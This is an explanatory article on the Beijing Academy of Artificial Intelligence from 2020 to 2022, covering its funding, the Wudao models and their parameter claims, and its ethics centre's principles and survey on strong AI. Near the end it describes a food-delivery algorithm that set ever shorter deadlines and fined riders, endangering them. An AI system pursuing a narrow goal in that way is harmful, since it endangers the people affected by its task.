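# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and AI safety, 2020 to 2022

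## How the academy was set up and what it was for

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI; in Chinese 智源研究院) is a non-profit research institute in Haidian, Beijing's university district. The city's science commission and the district government founded it in November 2018, with support from the national Ministry of Science and Technology. From 2020 to 2022 it was among the first institutions in China to build large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, and in 2021 it announced the Wudao (悟道) models. It also housed a centre for AI ethics and held a large conference. Because the academy sponsored both people who worried about AI and people who built it, it is a good case for studying how much those worries influenced AI development before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

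The academy is still active but has largely left language models to companies. Its main subject is now "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change (罗, *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*, June 2026). In late November 2026 it launched a platform for testing AI in robots, with safety as one of three themes, according to 东方财富网's *对话智源研究院王仲远* (2026).

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply listed organisations with American technology, and officials refuse licences for the academy by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused the academy of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence. The notice named no particular model, chip or purchase, so an outsider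 cannot use it to check the charge. The academy called the decision baseless and described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also pointed to its open research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety, as Cheng reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025). The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

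### Parameters, large models and GPT-3

A neural network, the kind of program behind all these systems, turns text or images into long lists of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers and adds up the results, repeating this through many layers to produce an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are, roughly, its parameters. An algorithm sets them during training. The network predicts, for example, the next word of a sentence, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts every parameter very slightly to make that word more likely. After billions of such steps, the parameters hold a good deal of grammar and a fair number of facts.

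Engineers used to train a separate network for each job, such as translating text or sorting reviews into good and bad. With a large pre-trained model, they first train one big network on broad data and then adapt it to many jobs. Chinese authors at the time called this a "big model" (大模型). Some researchers hoped this approach would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

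In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Users could often get it to do a new task by describing the task or typing in a few examples. Chinese laboratories followed quickly. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Several were larger than GPT-3. Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, had 207 billion parameters, and Yuan 1.0, released that October by the server maker Inspur, had 245 billion.

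Scaling laws, the finding that such models improve predictably as they grow, partly explain the rush. If the finding holds, a latecomer mostly needs machines, data and money, and can estimate in advance how capable a model they will produce. National feeling also played a part. OpenAI did not offer access to its models in China, and Ding and Xiao found a good deal of anxiety in Chinese media that the country would miss the development. Wang Zhongyuan, the academy's president since 2024, told 罗 that the academy was a follower in the era of language models.

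Parameter counts were an easy but rough way to follow the race. Huawei's model had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with about a fifth of the compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Huawei's team stopped training early, after 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training used 796 petaFLOP/s-days, compared with about 3,650 for GPT-3. One petaFLOP/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second.

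Even a fifth was far beyond the reach of an ordinary university group. An institution that could bring together money, machines and people from several places was obviously useful here, although nobody had designed the academy with GPT-3 in mind, since it was already eighteen months old when that model appeared.

### Money, partners and people

The academy opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology fair in Beijing, with the minister of science and technology and the mayor present. Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* that it was the city's third "new research and development institution", after one for brain research and one for quantum information. On the same day the city issued an action plan for AI, which the academy would carry out. According to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), the plan called for an open service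 platform, joint laboratories with companies and the training of researchers.

Most of what is known about the academy's early funding comes from a launch event in spring 2019. According to Huanqiu, the website of the newspaper Global Times, an official of the Beijing science commission said there that the commission's support for 2018 and 2019 came to 340 million yuan, about $50 million at the time. Haidian District contributed office space and help with recruitment. The partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the companies Baidu (search), Xiaomi (phones), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Megvii (image recognition) and Meituan (delivery). The word "private" in the academy's 2025 protest is a little odd given this support, though an institute can be legally separate from the government and still depend on its money, as this one seems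 to have done in its first years.

The academy devoted much of its effort to researchers who already had jobs elsewhere. Its scholar programme was to select 300 researchers over three years and pay each about 71,000 dollars a year, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). With all 300 in place, the grants would total about 21 million dollars a year, nearly as much as the commission's entire yearly support at the start. The grants came in four grades, from chief scientists down to young scientists, and gave the scholars unusual freedom. Huanqiu reported that they would have full control of their technical direction, staff, funds and equipment.

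The programme probably grew more slowly than planned. The academy had hoped to choose 100 scholars in 2019 but had 69 by the end of October. Three years after the founding, Beijing Daily reported 94 part-time scholars, though this figure may leave out people whose grants had ended. The newspaper also reported that the academy had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers, whom it would need for building models.

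Three men led the academy in its early years. Huang Tiejun, who headed the computer science department at Peking University, became the academy's first president in November 2018; some English sources translate the title as "dean". Zhang Hongjiang was chairman by the 2019 conference. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua, was vice-president responsible for academic work from at least the spring of 2019, and that autumn he also took charge of a new centre for open data.

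All three have since changed roles. 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), a record of a policy forum, lists Zhang as "founder and founding chairman" in March 2024. That month he also co-chaired a closed meeting on AI safety that the academy had initiated, and Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) identifies him as chair of the academy's academic advisory committee. Huang had become chairman by June 2026, according to 贝壳财经's *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026). Tang went into business with Zhipu, one of China's better-known model companies. In 网易's *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview on the portal NetEase, Wang describes such departures as the intended result. He says the academy takes on research that universities cannot do and companies do not want to do, then hands it over once a company could run it better.

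### The 2019 conference and Jeffrey Ding's doubt

The clearest example of this in practice, before there were any large models to show, is the academy's first big conference, on 31 October and 1 November 2019. About 1,500 people came, including more than 100 invited experts from China and six other countries. Most of the nine specialist forums covered technical subjects such as machine learning and chips, and one covered the ethics, safety and governance of AI.

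According to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), the vice-minister of science and technology, Li Meng, used his opening speech to warn against underrating AI by judging its future from its present, and against believing that "strong" AI, a term close in meaning to AGI, was about to arrive and fearing it. Li thought it was still rather distant, though he did ask for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society. General AI was still an acceptable topic at the conference. Zhu Songchun, then a professor in Los Angeles and a member of the academy's advisory committee, gave a talk that same morning on the way to achieve it.

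Huang then said that in its first year the academy had chosen scholars, opened joint laboratories with Megvii and the online retailer JD, released data sets, and set up an ethics centre, which had issued the Beijing AI Principles. His stated aim was for Beijing to become the world's source of ideas, theory, talent, business innovation and policy in AI.

Jeffrey Ding, the co-author of the 2023 study, was then a doctoral student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. After reading a contributor's notes from the conference, he asked there what the academy was adding. His test case was Objects365, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures in which people had marked some 10 million objects so that a program could learn to find them. Huang presented it as the academy's, but Ding pointed out that the paper introducing it was Megvii's and mentioned the academy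 only as a funder, alongside two established public schemes. He also could not see why Megvii or JD should need the academy for a joint laboratory when they could go to Tsinghua directly. His self-described "cynical take" was that the academy let officials believe they were doing exciting things with AI. He thought more highly of Peng Cheng Lab, a state laboratory in Shenzhen that offered outsiders the use of a very large computer, which they clearly lacked.

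He wrote that he was not denying that the academy did good work on AI ethics and safety. This was faint praise, and he gave no argument for it beyond a reference to an earlier issue of the newsletter. Still, the academy had published the principles under its own name, which could hardly be said of Objects365.

Ding seems to have been right about the data set, and the academy's own rules support him. Huanqiu reported that whatever a joint laboratory produced with academy money would belong to the institution that did the work. His objection is weaker in treating the academy as just another laboratory. BAAI presents itself in English as a "collaborative hub" that brings universities and companies together and lets scientists work on basic problems. A funder and organiser does not need to write the papers, but it is then very hard to tell what difference it makes. Beijing Daily credits the academy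 with having "assisted" more than 1,470 papers in three years, and professors at Tsinghua and Peking University would surely have written many of them anyway.

### Shared staff, shared computers and unclear ownership

After GPT-3, the hub had work to do that its members could not easily do alone. By 2023 Ding had a noticeably higher opinion of the academy. Ding and Xiao call it perhaps the most prominent of China's three big state-sponsored AI laboratories, and apparently the country's most ambitious project explicitly aimed at AGI. They contrast the usual method, in which a national foundation hands out research grants, with the academy's, which brought researchers, companies and computing power together around a few expensive models.

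Their list of 26 models supports this. The academy was a developer of nine, seven of them jointly with Tsinghua. It supplied the computing power for one language model in 2021. Researchers from the academy, Tsinghua, the technology company Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab used one of China's largest supercomputers for another in 2022. Ding had missed this sort of contribution in 2019.

Pooling also made it hard to say whose models these were. Two systems on the list carry the Wudao name, but their listed developers are Renmin University and other institutions, not the academy. The organisation that announced such a model may not be the one that decided what went into it or tested it before release.

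This matters for safety because it affected who could have insisted on it. A scholar with a university job and full control of the technical direction would have had to follow a safety rule from the academy only if the academy made it a condition of funding. It is less certain how far this applied to Wudao. Huang had said in 2019 that the academy would organise work on major subjects more firmly while leaving room for free exploration, and a programme of large models was surely a major subject. Even so, central control had its limits. In April 2022 the academy had to withdraw a survey of large models by about 100 authors after readers found plagiarism in it. Ding and Xiao took the affair as a sign that the academy might struggle to coordinate so many collaborators and check the quality of their work.

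## The Wudao models and the claim of 1.75 trillion parameters

Wudao is a family of models that the academy released in stages in 2021. It announced the first, Wen Hui, on 11 January, and presented it again in March with three others as Wudao 1.0. The better-supported date for Wudao 2.0 is 1 June, though some accounts give 31 May. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* gives June, and the academy announced the release together with the opening of its yearly conference.

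Press coverage focused on Wudao 2.0, which reportedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Tsinghua called it the largest language model in the world. The parameter count is probably true, but many readers inferred far too much from it.

### The four models of Wudao 1.0

Tang Jie led the work, with more than 100 researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere.

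Wen Yuan was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, which the team had already released in December 2020 under the name CPM. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020, *CPM*) trained it on about 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, mostly from encyclopedias and web pages, using 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs for two weeks. According to the technology news site Synced, Wen Yuan did about as well as GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks and beat the average person on several.

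The results in the paper are more modest. The model did well at picking a missing idiom from ten candidates, getting 68.5% right without special training. But when it had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, it scored 44%, while a program that always answered "neither" would have scored 37%. It gave exactly the expected answer to only 1.3% of questions about Wikipedia passages, partly because it tended to ramble. The academy may have improved the model by March, though its size was the same.

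Wen Lan matched pictures with text. It had a billion parameters, and Synced reported that its developers trained it on 50 million image-text pairs. According to Ding and Xiao, the training used 128 of Nvidia's newer A100 chips for a week. Synced also reported that the model scored 5% higher than the previous winner on a Chinese test of image captions.

Wen Hui, with 11.3 billion parameters, was the most ambitious of the four. The academy wanted it to reason as well as write, and said that its poems came close to human ones in a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's work from a person's. Its training method came from *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021), and involves blanking out stretches of text and having the network fill them in word by word. Short blanks mostly teach the network to understand text, while blanks covering half a document or more teach it to write.

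The hardware used to train Wen Hui is uncertain. Ding and Xiao list 64 V100s for two and a half days, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which can hardly be right for a model of this size. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so this would have been enough to train Wen Hui on fewer than 2 billion tokens. CPM, less than a quarter of its size, trained on about 60 billion. The largest model in the training set-up described by Du and colleagues has 515 million parameters, so Ding and Xiao's figure probably belongs to one of those smaller models.

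Wen Su dealt with proteins and genes. It was based on BERT, a Google language model, and trained on data including a 100-gigabyte protein database and genetic data from human immune cells and 10,000 drug-resistant bacteria. Synced doesn't give its parameter count or hardware. Tang's group published a similar model that August, without using the name Wen Su. In *Modeling Protein Using Large-scale Pretrain Language Model*, Xiao, Qiu and colleagues (2021) treated a protein as a sentence with amino acids for words, hid 15% of the amino acids and trained the network to predict the hidden ones. Their largest version had 3 billion parameters and took about three weeks to train on 480 V100s. It was twice as accurate as an earlier benchmark model at predicting which amino acids touch when a protein folds (0.75 against 0.36), but no better at predicting how brightly a protein glows.

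### How a mixture of experts works

The software FastMoE was the part of Wudao 1.0 that mattered most for the figure of 1.75 trillion parameters. Google had already trained a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, but its system depended on Google's own chips. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for ordinary GPUs and PyTorch, a popular programming toolkit.

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with a pool of smaller networks, the experts, and a gate that chooses among them. When a token arrives, the gate gives each expert a score. The program keeps the few experts with the highest scores, often one or two, and runs the token through those alone. It then multiplies each chosen expert's output by its score and adds up the results:

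$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} s_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token in numerical form, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. Because the scores are part of the output, training improves the gate along with the experts.

A hypothetical model might have 3 billion parameters that every token uses and 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each. The gate picks two experts per token. The model would have 3 + 64 = 67 billion parameters in total, but each token would use only 3 + 2 = 5 billion. Doubling the number of experts would raise the total to 131 billion, and each token would still use 5 billion. The larger model would need more memory but hardly any more arithmetic, so the total can keep growing with little change in the work done on each token.

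CPM-2, the successor to Wen Yuan and part of Wudao 2.0, began as a dense model with 11 billion parameters (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021, *CPM-2*). The researchers then made 31 extra copies of certain layers, at about 6 billion parameters per copy, to start a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts and 198 billion parameters. Each token uses only one expert, so it still passes through roughly 11 billion parameters. At the moment of copying, the larger model contained no information that the dense model lacked, and the copies become different from one another only through further training.

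It is hard to say how far that training succeeded, because the paper's quality scores are for the dense model. That model beat Google's slightly larger mT5 by about 4% overall, and solved 69% of a set of primary-school maths problems, compared with mT5's 62%. For the mixture, the team reported how fast it ran on a single GPU.

Training compute shows the same gap. Ding and Xiao put Alibaba's M6-T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, at 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, and Inspur's Yuan 1.0, a dense model with 245 billion, at 4.1 × 10²³. M6-T had about four times as many parameters but used about one seventy-fifth of the compute. Their table gives Alibaba's later M6-10T, which had ten trillion parameters, the same compute as M6-T.

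In a test by He and colleagues, a mixture's extra parameters improved its predictions with little extra arithmetic per token. They trained a small dense model and a mixture with 96 experts per layer for 70 hours each on eight GPUs. The dense model got through its training steps about three times as fast, but the mixture ended up predicting text better. However, eight GPUs was the largest test in the paper, and the software could not yet spread work evenly among the experts. Moving data between chips was also so slow that two GPUs together ran at half the speed of one. The 47-fold speed-up that Synced and Tsinghua both mention is relative to a simple PyTorch program for mixtures, so it is not evidence about training at the scale of a trillion parameters.

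### What Wudao 2.0 contained

Ding and Xiao found that Wudao 2.0 was a series of separate models, although press coverage in 2021 described it as one system that could write, draw and predict the shapes of proteins. They name CPM-2; CogView, an image generator; a second version of Wen Lan; and M6, a 100-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba and Tsinghua.

At the 2021 conference the developers said that Wudao 2.0 had set new records on nine international benchmarks, including image labelling, image generation and learning language tasks from a few examples. They compared it with GPT-3 and with image models such as OpenAI's DALL-E and CLIP. At least some of the records belonged to much smaller models, so they do not show that one giant model beat all its rivals. Ding and Xiao also doubt that the language scores are comparable with GPT-3's, since the teams may have worded their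 prompts differently.

CogView, with 4 billion parameters, held the record in image generation. Ding, Yang and colleagues (*CogView*, 2021) trained it on 30 million pictures with Chinese text, using 512 V100s. (The first author is Ming Ding of Tsinghua, not Jeffrey Ding.) One network turns each picture into a grid of 1,024 tokens. A second, built like GPT, learns to continue the text with picture tokens as if they were words.

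The usual measure for such models compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. On ordinary pictures CogView scored 27.1 and DALL-E 27.5, while two older systems scored 26.5. CogView had a clear lead only after the testers blurred all the pictures slightly, when it scored 19.4 against DALL-E's 28.0. The blurring has some justification, since both systems lose fine detail when they turn pictures into tokens, and the test followed DALL-E's own procedure. But the claim that CogView is better than DALL-E depends on it. In a separate trial that did not include DALL-E, people chose CogView's picture as the best of a group 37% of the time, which put it far ahead of the older systems.

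*Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, October 2021) described the new Wen Lan. The team trained it for about ten days on 112 A100s, with 650 million pairs of images and text from the Chinese web. One network encodes the image and another the text, and training moves the encodings of matching pairs closer together and those of other pairs further apart. The team tested it on sorting aerial photographs, classifying news, finding pictures from captions and answering questions about images. With no special training, it sorted one set of aerial photographs correctly 58.1% of the time, against 51.0% for the best version of CLIP in the comparison, and on another set it led by less than two points. These are good results for a system that matches pictures to text, but they are weak evidence for the paper's claim of a "transformative stride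 towards AGI".

The reports on training data are as hard to reconcile as those on the models. The figure given at the launch was 4.9 terabytes, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. Zhang and colleagues, who trained CPM-2 on the academy's text collection, WuDaoCorpora, instead report 2.3 terabytes of Chinese and only 0.3 of English, from sources such as encyclopedias, novels, news and reviews. CogView's data set took up 2.5 terabytes, exactly what remains of the 4.9 after subtracting the text. The launch figure was most likely a total for several models, in which case no single model was trained on all of it.

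Zhang and colleagues call their text "cleaned" but do not describe how the cleaning handled personal data, and they cite a separate paper for the corpus. For Wen Lan, Fei and colleagues collected pictures and text from news sites, encyclopedias and social media. They removed only pornographic and "sensitive" material and left the rest unedited to keep the data natural. Unless "sensitive" covered private details, any personal information in the social media posts went into training.

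### The evidence for the 1.75-trillion model

The models that Ding and Xiao name have fewer than 320 billion parameters in total, even counting both versions of CPM-2, so the 1.75 trillion figure cannot be their sum. There must have been another, much larger model, but Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes it.

Tsinghua's account comes closest to a description from the builders. It says Wen Hui was "partly trained on" a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and calls FastMoE the foundation for building a model of that size. It also mentions 320 GPUs, but these are for the 198-billion-parameter version of CPM-2. It compares them with 10,000 GPUs for GPT-3 as a sign of efficiency. The comparison is unfair because GPT-3 uses about sixteen times as many parameters on each token.

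For the largest model, the account doesn't give the hardware, the number of training tokens or the number of parameters used per token. Without the last two figures, "1.75 trillion" mostly describes how much memory the model needed. In January 2022, seven months after the launch, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on Microsoft's rival system, noted that results of large-scale training with FastMoE "are not available yet".

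The academy very likely built a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Google had passed 1.6 trillion months earlier, the team had suitable software, and CPM-2 shows how easily parameters can be multiplied by copying. It is much less certain that anyone trained the model long enough to make the extra parameters useful, and the case for calling it ten times GPT-3 in anything but parameter count is weak. The lack of information matters for safety too, because outsiders could read about the data and tests behind CPM-2, CogView and Wen Lan and object to them, but had very little to examine for the model that made the academy famous.

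### BaGuaLu, Chinchilla and GLM-130B

The academy and its partners later moved to much larger parameter counts. In April 2022 they presented BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts models on the new Sunway supercomputer. That machine uses Chinese-designed processors and has 102,400 computing nodes, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025).

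Accounts of BaGuaLu's size differ by a factor of twelve. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a survey, lists it at 174 trillion parameters and compares this with the number of synapses in a human brain. Ding and Xiao write in one place that the team trained a model of that size, but their table gives 14.5 trillion, with the ability to train "up to" 174 trillion. The table is probably right, since the original paper's title refers only to "targeting" brain scale. The team presented BaGuaLu at a symposium on parallel programming, and Ding and Xiao give no benchmark results for it, though they do for most other models. BaGuaLu was an achievement in computer engineering, but it provides little evidence of what a model of that size could do.

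Meanwhile, the case for judging models by parameter count was weakening. In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, doubling a model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on with the same compute. DeepMind found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that size and data should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute.

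Huawei's PanGu-α was trained on 40 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the recommended amount. The much smaller CPM, at about 23 tokens per parameter, was close to the ideal, presumably by chance. DeepMind worked out its ratio for dense models, so it does not apply directly to mixture-of-experts models, which also face the data problem. If 32 experts share the tokens evenly and each token goes to one expert, each expert learns from about 3% of the text. Ding and Xiao say that the race for ever larger models slowed after Chinchilla.

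GLM-130B, which the academy, Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu released in August 2022, fits this change, though it is unclear whether Chinchilla influenced its design. It was a dense model for Chinese and English with 130 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, and took two months to train on A100s. It had less than a hundredth as many parameters as BaGuaLu's model, but used about twelve times as many on each token as CPM-2's 198-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Its developers let outsiders download it, run it on a single server and test it.

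### What became of the builders

Much of the work moved into companies. Tang and his team had created Zhipu to develop uses for Wudao, and the company continued the GLM series. Yang Zhilin, who co-wrote the GLM and FastMoE papers, later founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

Zhipu and Moonshot both returned to mixtures of experts. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a version with many small experts the standard design for scaling up language models. It lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion and uses about 33 billion. The Wudao team had therefore chosen the right design in 2021, but developers now commonly publish the number of parameters used for each token along with the total.

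Zhai Jidong, another co-author of FastMoE, stayed at Tsinghua and worked on BaGuaLu-2 with colleagues who also belong to a start-up, Qingcheng.AI. They trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. One of their main difficulties was an old problem in which too many tokens are sent to a few experts. This happened in about 3% of training steps, and the chips holding those experts could run out of memory and halt the run.

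## Zeng Yi's ethics centre and its principles

While Tang Jie's team built Wudao, another group at the academy worked on AI ethics. Its head was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose technical research is on AI modelled on the brain. Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. The principles, which came out a year before GPT-3, mention the risks of AGI and of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect.

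### The centre, its names and its powers

The academy probably set up the centre in early 2019. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), a December 2018 comparison of existing AI ethics codes, does not list the academy as an affiliation for any of the three. Huang Tiejun credited the centre with issuing the principles, so if he was accurate, it existed by May 2019.

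The centre's name varies between sources. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yi Zeng*, from a fellowship of 2018 to 2020, gives it as "AI Ethics and Governance". By September 2020 Zeng's title referred to "Ethics and Sustainable Development", according to Younas and Babadjanova's *Beijing Consensus of Artificial Intelligence for Children*. An undated profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA has "Ethics and Safety". The order of the names is uncertain, because the GESDA profile mentions a UNESCO post that Zeng took up only in March 2020, and some profiles may have been out of date. The names therefore don't establish that the academy dropped "safety" as it lost interest in the subject.

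Some press reports overstated Zeng's position. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) called him "BAAI director", perhaps shortening his title at the ethics centre, but BAAI's president was Huang. The mistake matters because a president might have been able to hold back a model, while there is no sign that the head of the ethics centre could.

It is hard to say who besides Zeng worked at the centre. Lu Enmeng and Huangfu Cunqing, his co-authors in 2018, belonged to the Institute of Automation. Zeng and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price also launched a China-UK centre for AI ethics in November 2019, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Because Zeng led several overlapping bodies, it is often unclear which of them did a given piece of work.

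*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a June 2021 study by the German institute MERICS, gives the fullest outside description of the academy's centre. It presents the centre as a place for research on ethics, governance and sustainable development. No known document gave the centre the power to approve, delay or stop a project.

### From 27 codes to the Beijing AI Principles

Zeng's 2018 comparison helps explain what he put into the principles. He and his co-authors collected 27 codes from governments, companies, universities and non-profits, and chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and AGI. They added words with similar meanings, using a program that had learned from news articles which words occur in similar contexts. They counted a code as covering a topic if it contained any of that topic's words.

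Companies wrote a lot about collaboration and less about security and privacy. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than universities and non-profits. Most of the codes left out AGI and superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues recommended long-term planning for both. They also wrote that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously.

The Beijing AI Principles would score ten out of ten on this test, since they contain at least one keyword for every topic. But the test is crude, because a single mention of "superintelligence" counts as much as a detailed plan for dealing with it.

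Zeng led the drafting of the principles, and MERICS reports that universities and companies took part in the deliberations. It is not known who asked for which wording. The academy released the principles on 25 May 2019. A reprint in a German data-protection journal and the news site TechNode give the date as 28 May, but Xinhua had reported the release two days earlier, on 26 May.

Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text on the first day. TechNode also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. Xinhua mentions them only as members of the alliance, and membership is a weaker commitment than a company's own signature.

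### What the principles ask of developers

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* consist of fifteen short paragraphs. Seven are about research and development, three about use and five about governance.

"Control Risks" belongs to the first group. Under it, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems, to protect the data, the system itself and its surroundings. This covers most of what engineers mean by safety, but it sets no minimum level of reliability and no test that a system must pass before release, so a laboratory could claim to comply by making its model slightly more reliable each year.

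The passage on AGI comes last, under the heading "Long-term Planning". It encourages ongoing research into the possible dangers of AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence", and adds that "strategic designs should be considered" to keep AI beneficial. The wording does not require anyone to do the research or adopt a design. The passage is also grouped with the principles on governance, so it is not clearly addressed to the people building large models.

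"Be Responsible" is the principle that comes closest to imposing a duty on a team like Wudao's. Under it, researchers and developers should take "concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products. It doesn't require them to publish what they did or show it to anyone.

Some of the principles can also conflict. "Open and Share" encourages open platforms, but once outsiders have downloaded a model, its developers can no longer control its use. The principles include no rule for deciding between openness and control.

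Another principle is that the people a system affects should give informed consent, and that there should be ways to withdraw data when something unexpected happens. The Wen Lan team probably could not have done this for the pictures and text it had collected from the web.

### The principles on AI for children

One of the fifteen principles calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and the academy produced a set for children on 14 September 2020. Zeng argued that children were increasingly exposed to AI through online courses, games and other software but had little ability to judge its risks. According to Younas and Babadjanova, he also said that no such principles existed anywhere in the world. That would have been true only briefly, because UNICEF published its own draft, *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020), the same month.

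*Artificial Intelligence for Children* has nineteen principles, and its web page lists fifteen endorsers. Seven are the academy and institutes of Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other eight are an industry alliance, Xiaomi, Megvii, the security company 360, and four education organisations: TAL, Gaosi, Tongxing Academy and Geekbang. The page invites more organisations to join, so some of the fifteen may have signed after the release.

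Several of the principles are more specific than those of 2019. Parents and children should be able to refuse data collection and have data erased, and developers should tell them when they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. The text also calls for laws and review bodies, with severe punishment for those who use AI to violate children's rights. But it leaves these measures to the state, and the endorsers did not agree to any inspection of their own products.

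### The "symbiotic society"

Zeng set out the wider idea behind this work in his November 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*. He contrasts three ways of seeing AI: as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy. He associates the last view with most Western countries. He prefers partnership, and bases it on the Confucian idea of harmony, with parallels in the Japanese *wa* and the African *ubuntu*. The Beijing AI Principles call this "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, explained in an essay for the British foundation Nesta that by this Zeng means living things evolving in harmony instead of competing.

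Zeng means this partly as a forecast. One slide shows machines becoming more like humans and humans more like machines until they meet in a new kind of conscious being. In 2018 he and his co-authors already wanted principles that considered both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". This goes well beyond the 2019 text, under which AI should simply serve humanity.

Zeng did not think that existing machines were close to this. They process information, he wrote, but do not understand it. His example was food delivery in China, where an algorithm set ever shorter delivery times and fined riders who were late, although hurrying through traffic could kill them. The system did not understand what killing a person means. One of the companies on the slide, Meituan, is a partner of the academy, so Zeng was evidently willing to criticise the academy's partners in public. He also objected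 to cameras that read pupils' faces and emotions in class, a practice the children's principles do not mention.

The delivery example is an early, clear description of a central problem in AI safety: a system can pursue the goal its designers gave it and still do harm because they left something out. Zeng made the same point by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. "Symbiosis" is less useful here. It describes a good outcome, but the slides contain no method for training a machine to pursue that outcome or for testing whether it does.

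The slides also include an update of the comparison of principles, which covered 76 sets by the end of October 2020. No set dealt with more than 70% of the topics on a more detailed list. Zeng concluded that the sets complement one another and should not compete. Combining them is a sensible way to fill gaps in wording, but the result would still be voluntary.

### The survey on strong AI

In 2021 Zeng and Sun Kang surveyed people in China on whether "strong AI", their term for AGI and superintelligence together, could and should be developed. The survey ran from 18 May to 14 July, and the academy announced Wudao 2.0 during that time. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), published in March 2023, lists the institutions behind the survey as the ethics centre at the Institute of Automation and the Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng also directed. The academy's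 Huang joined the first discussions and helped reach other organisations, and the academy was one of four bodies that invited experts.

The questionnaire had 13 questions and received 1,032 valid responses. About 14% of the participants were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI development. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and the rest from other professions. The team shared the link publicly and through WeChat. Participants were self-selected, so the results may not represent Chinese researchers in general.

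More than 76% of the participants working in AI thought strong AI was achievable. Among all participants, 77% said people should develop it and 68% said it posed an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have held both views. Support for developing it was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, or about 35 of 55 people.

The 63 participants with honours from the academy or the three professional societies were slightly more favourable and also more worried, with 79% wanting strong AI and 72% seeing an existential risk. In written answers, participants mentioned loss of control more than any other danger. About 69% of all participants thought strong AI could live in harmony with humans, and almost the same share thought humans would be willing to live in harmony with it.

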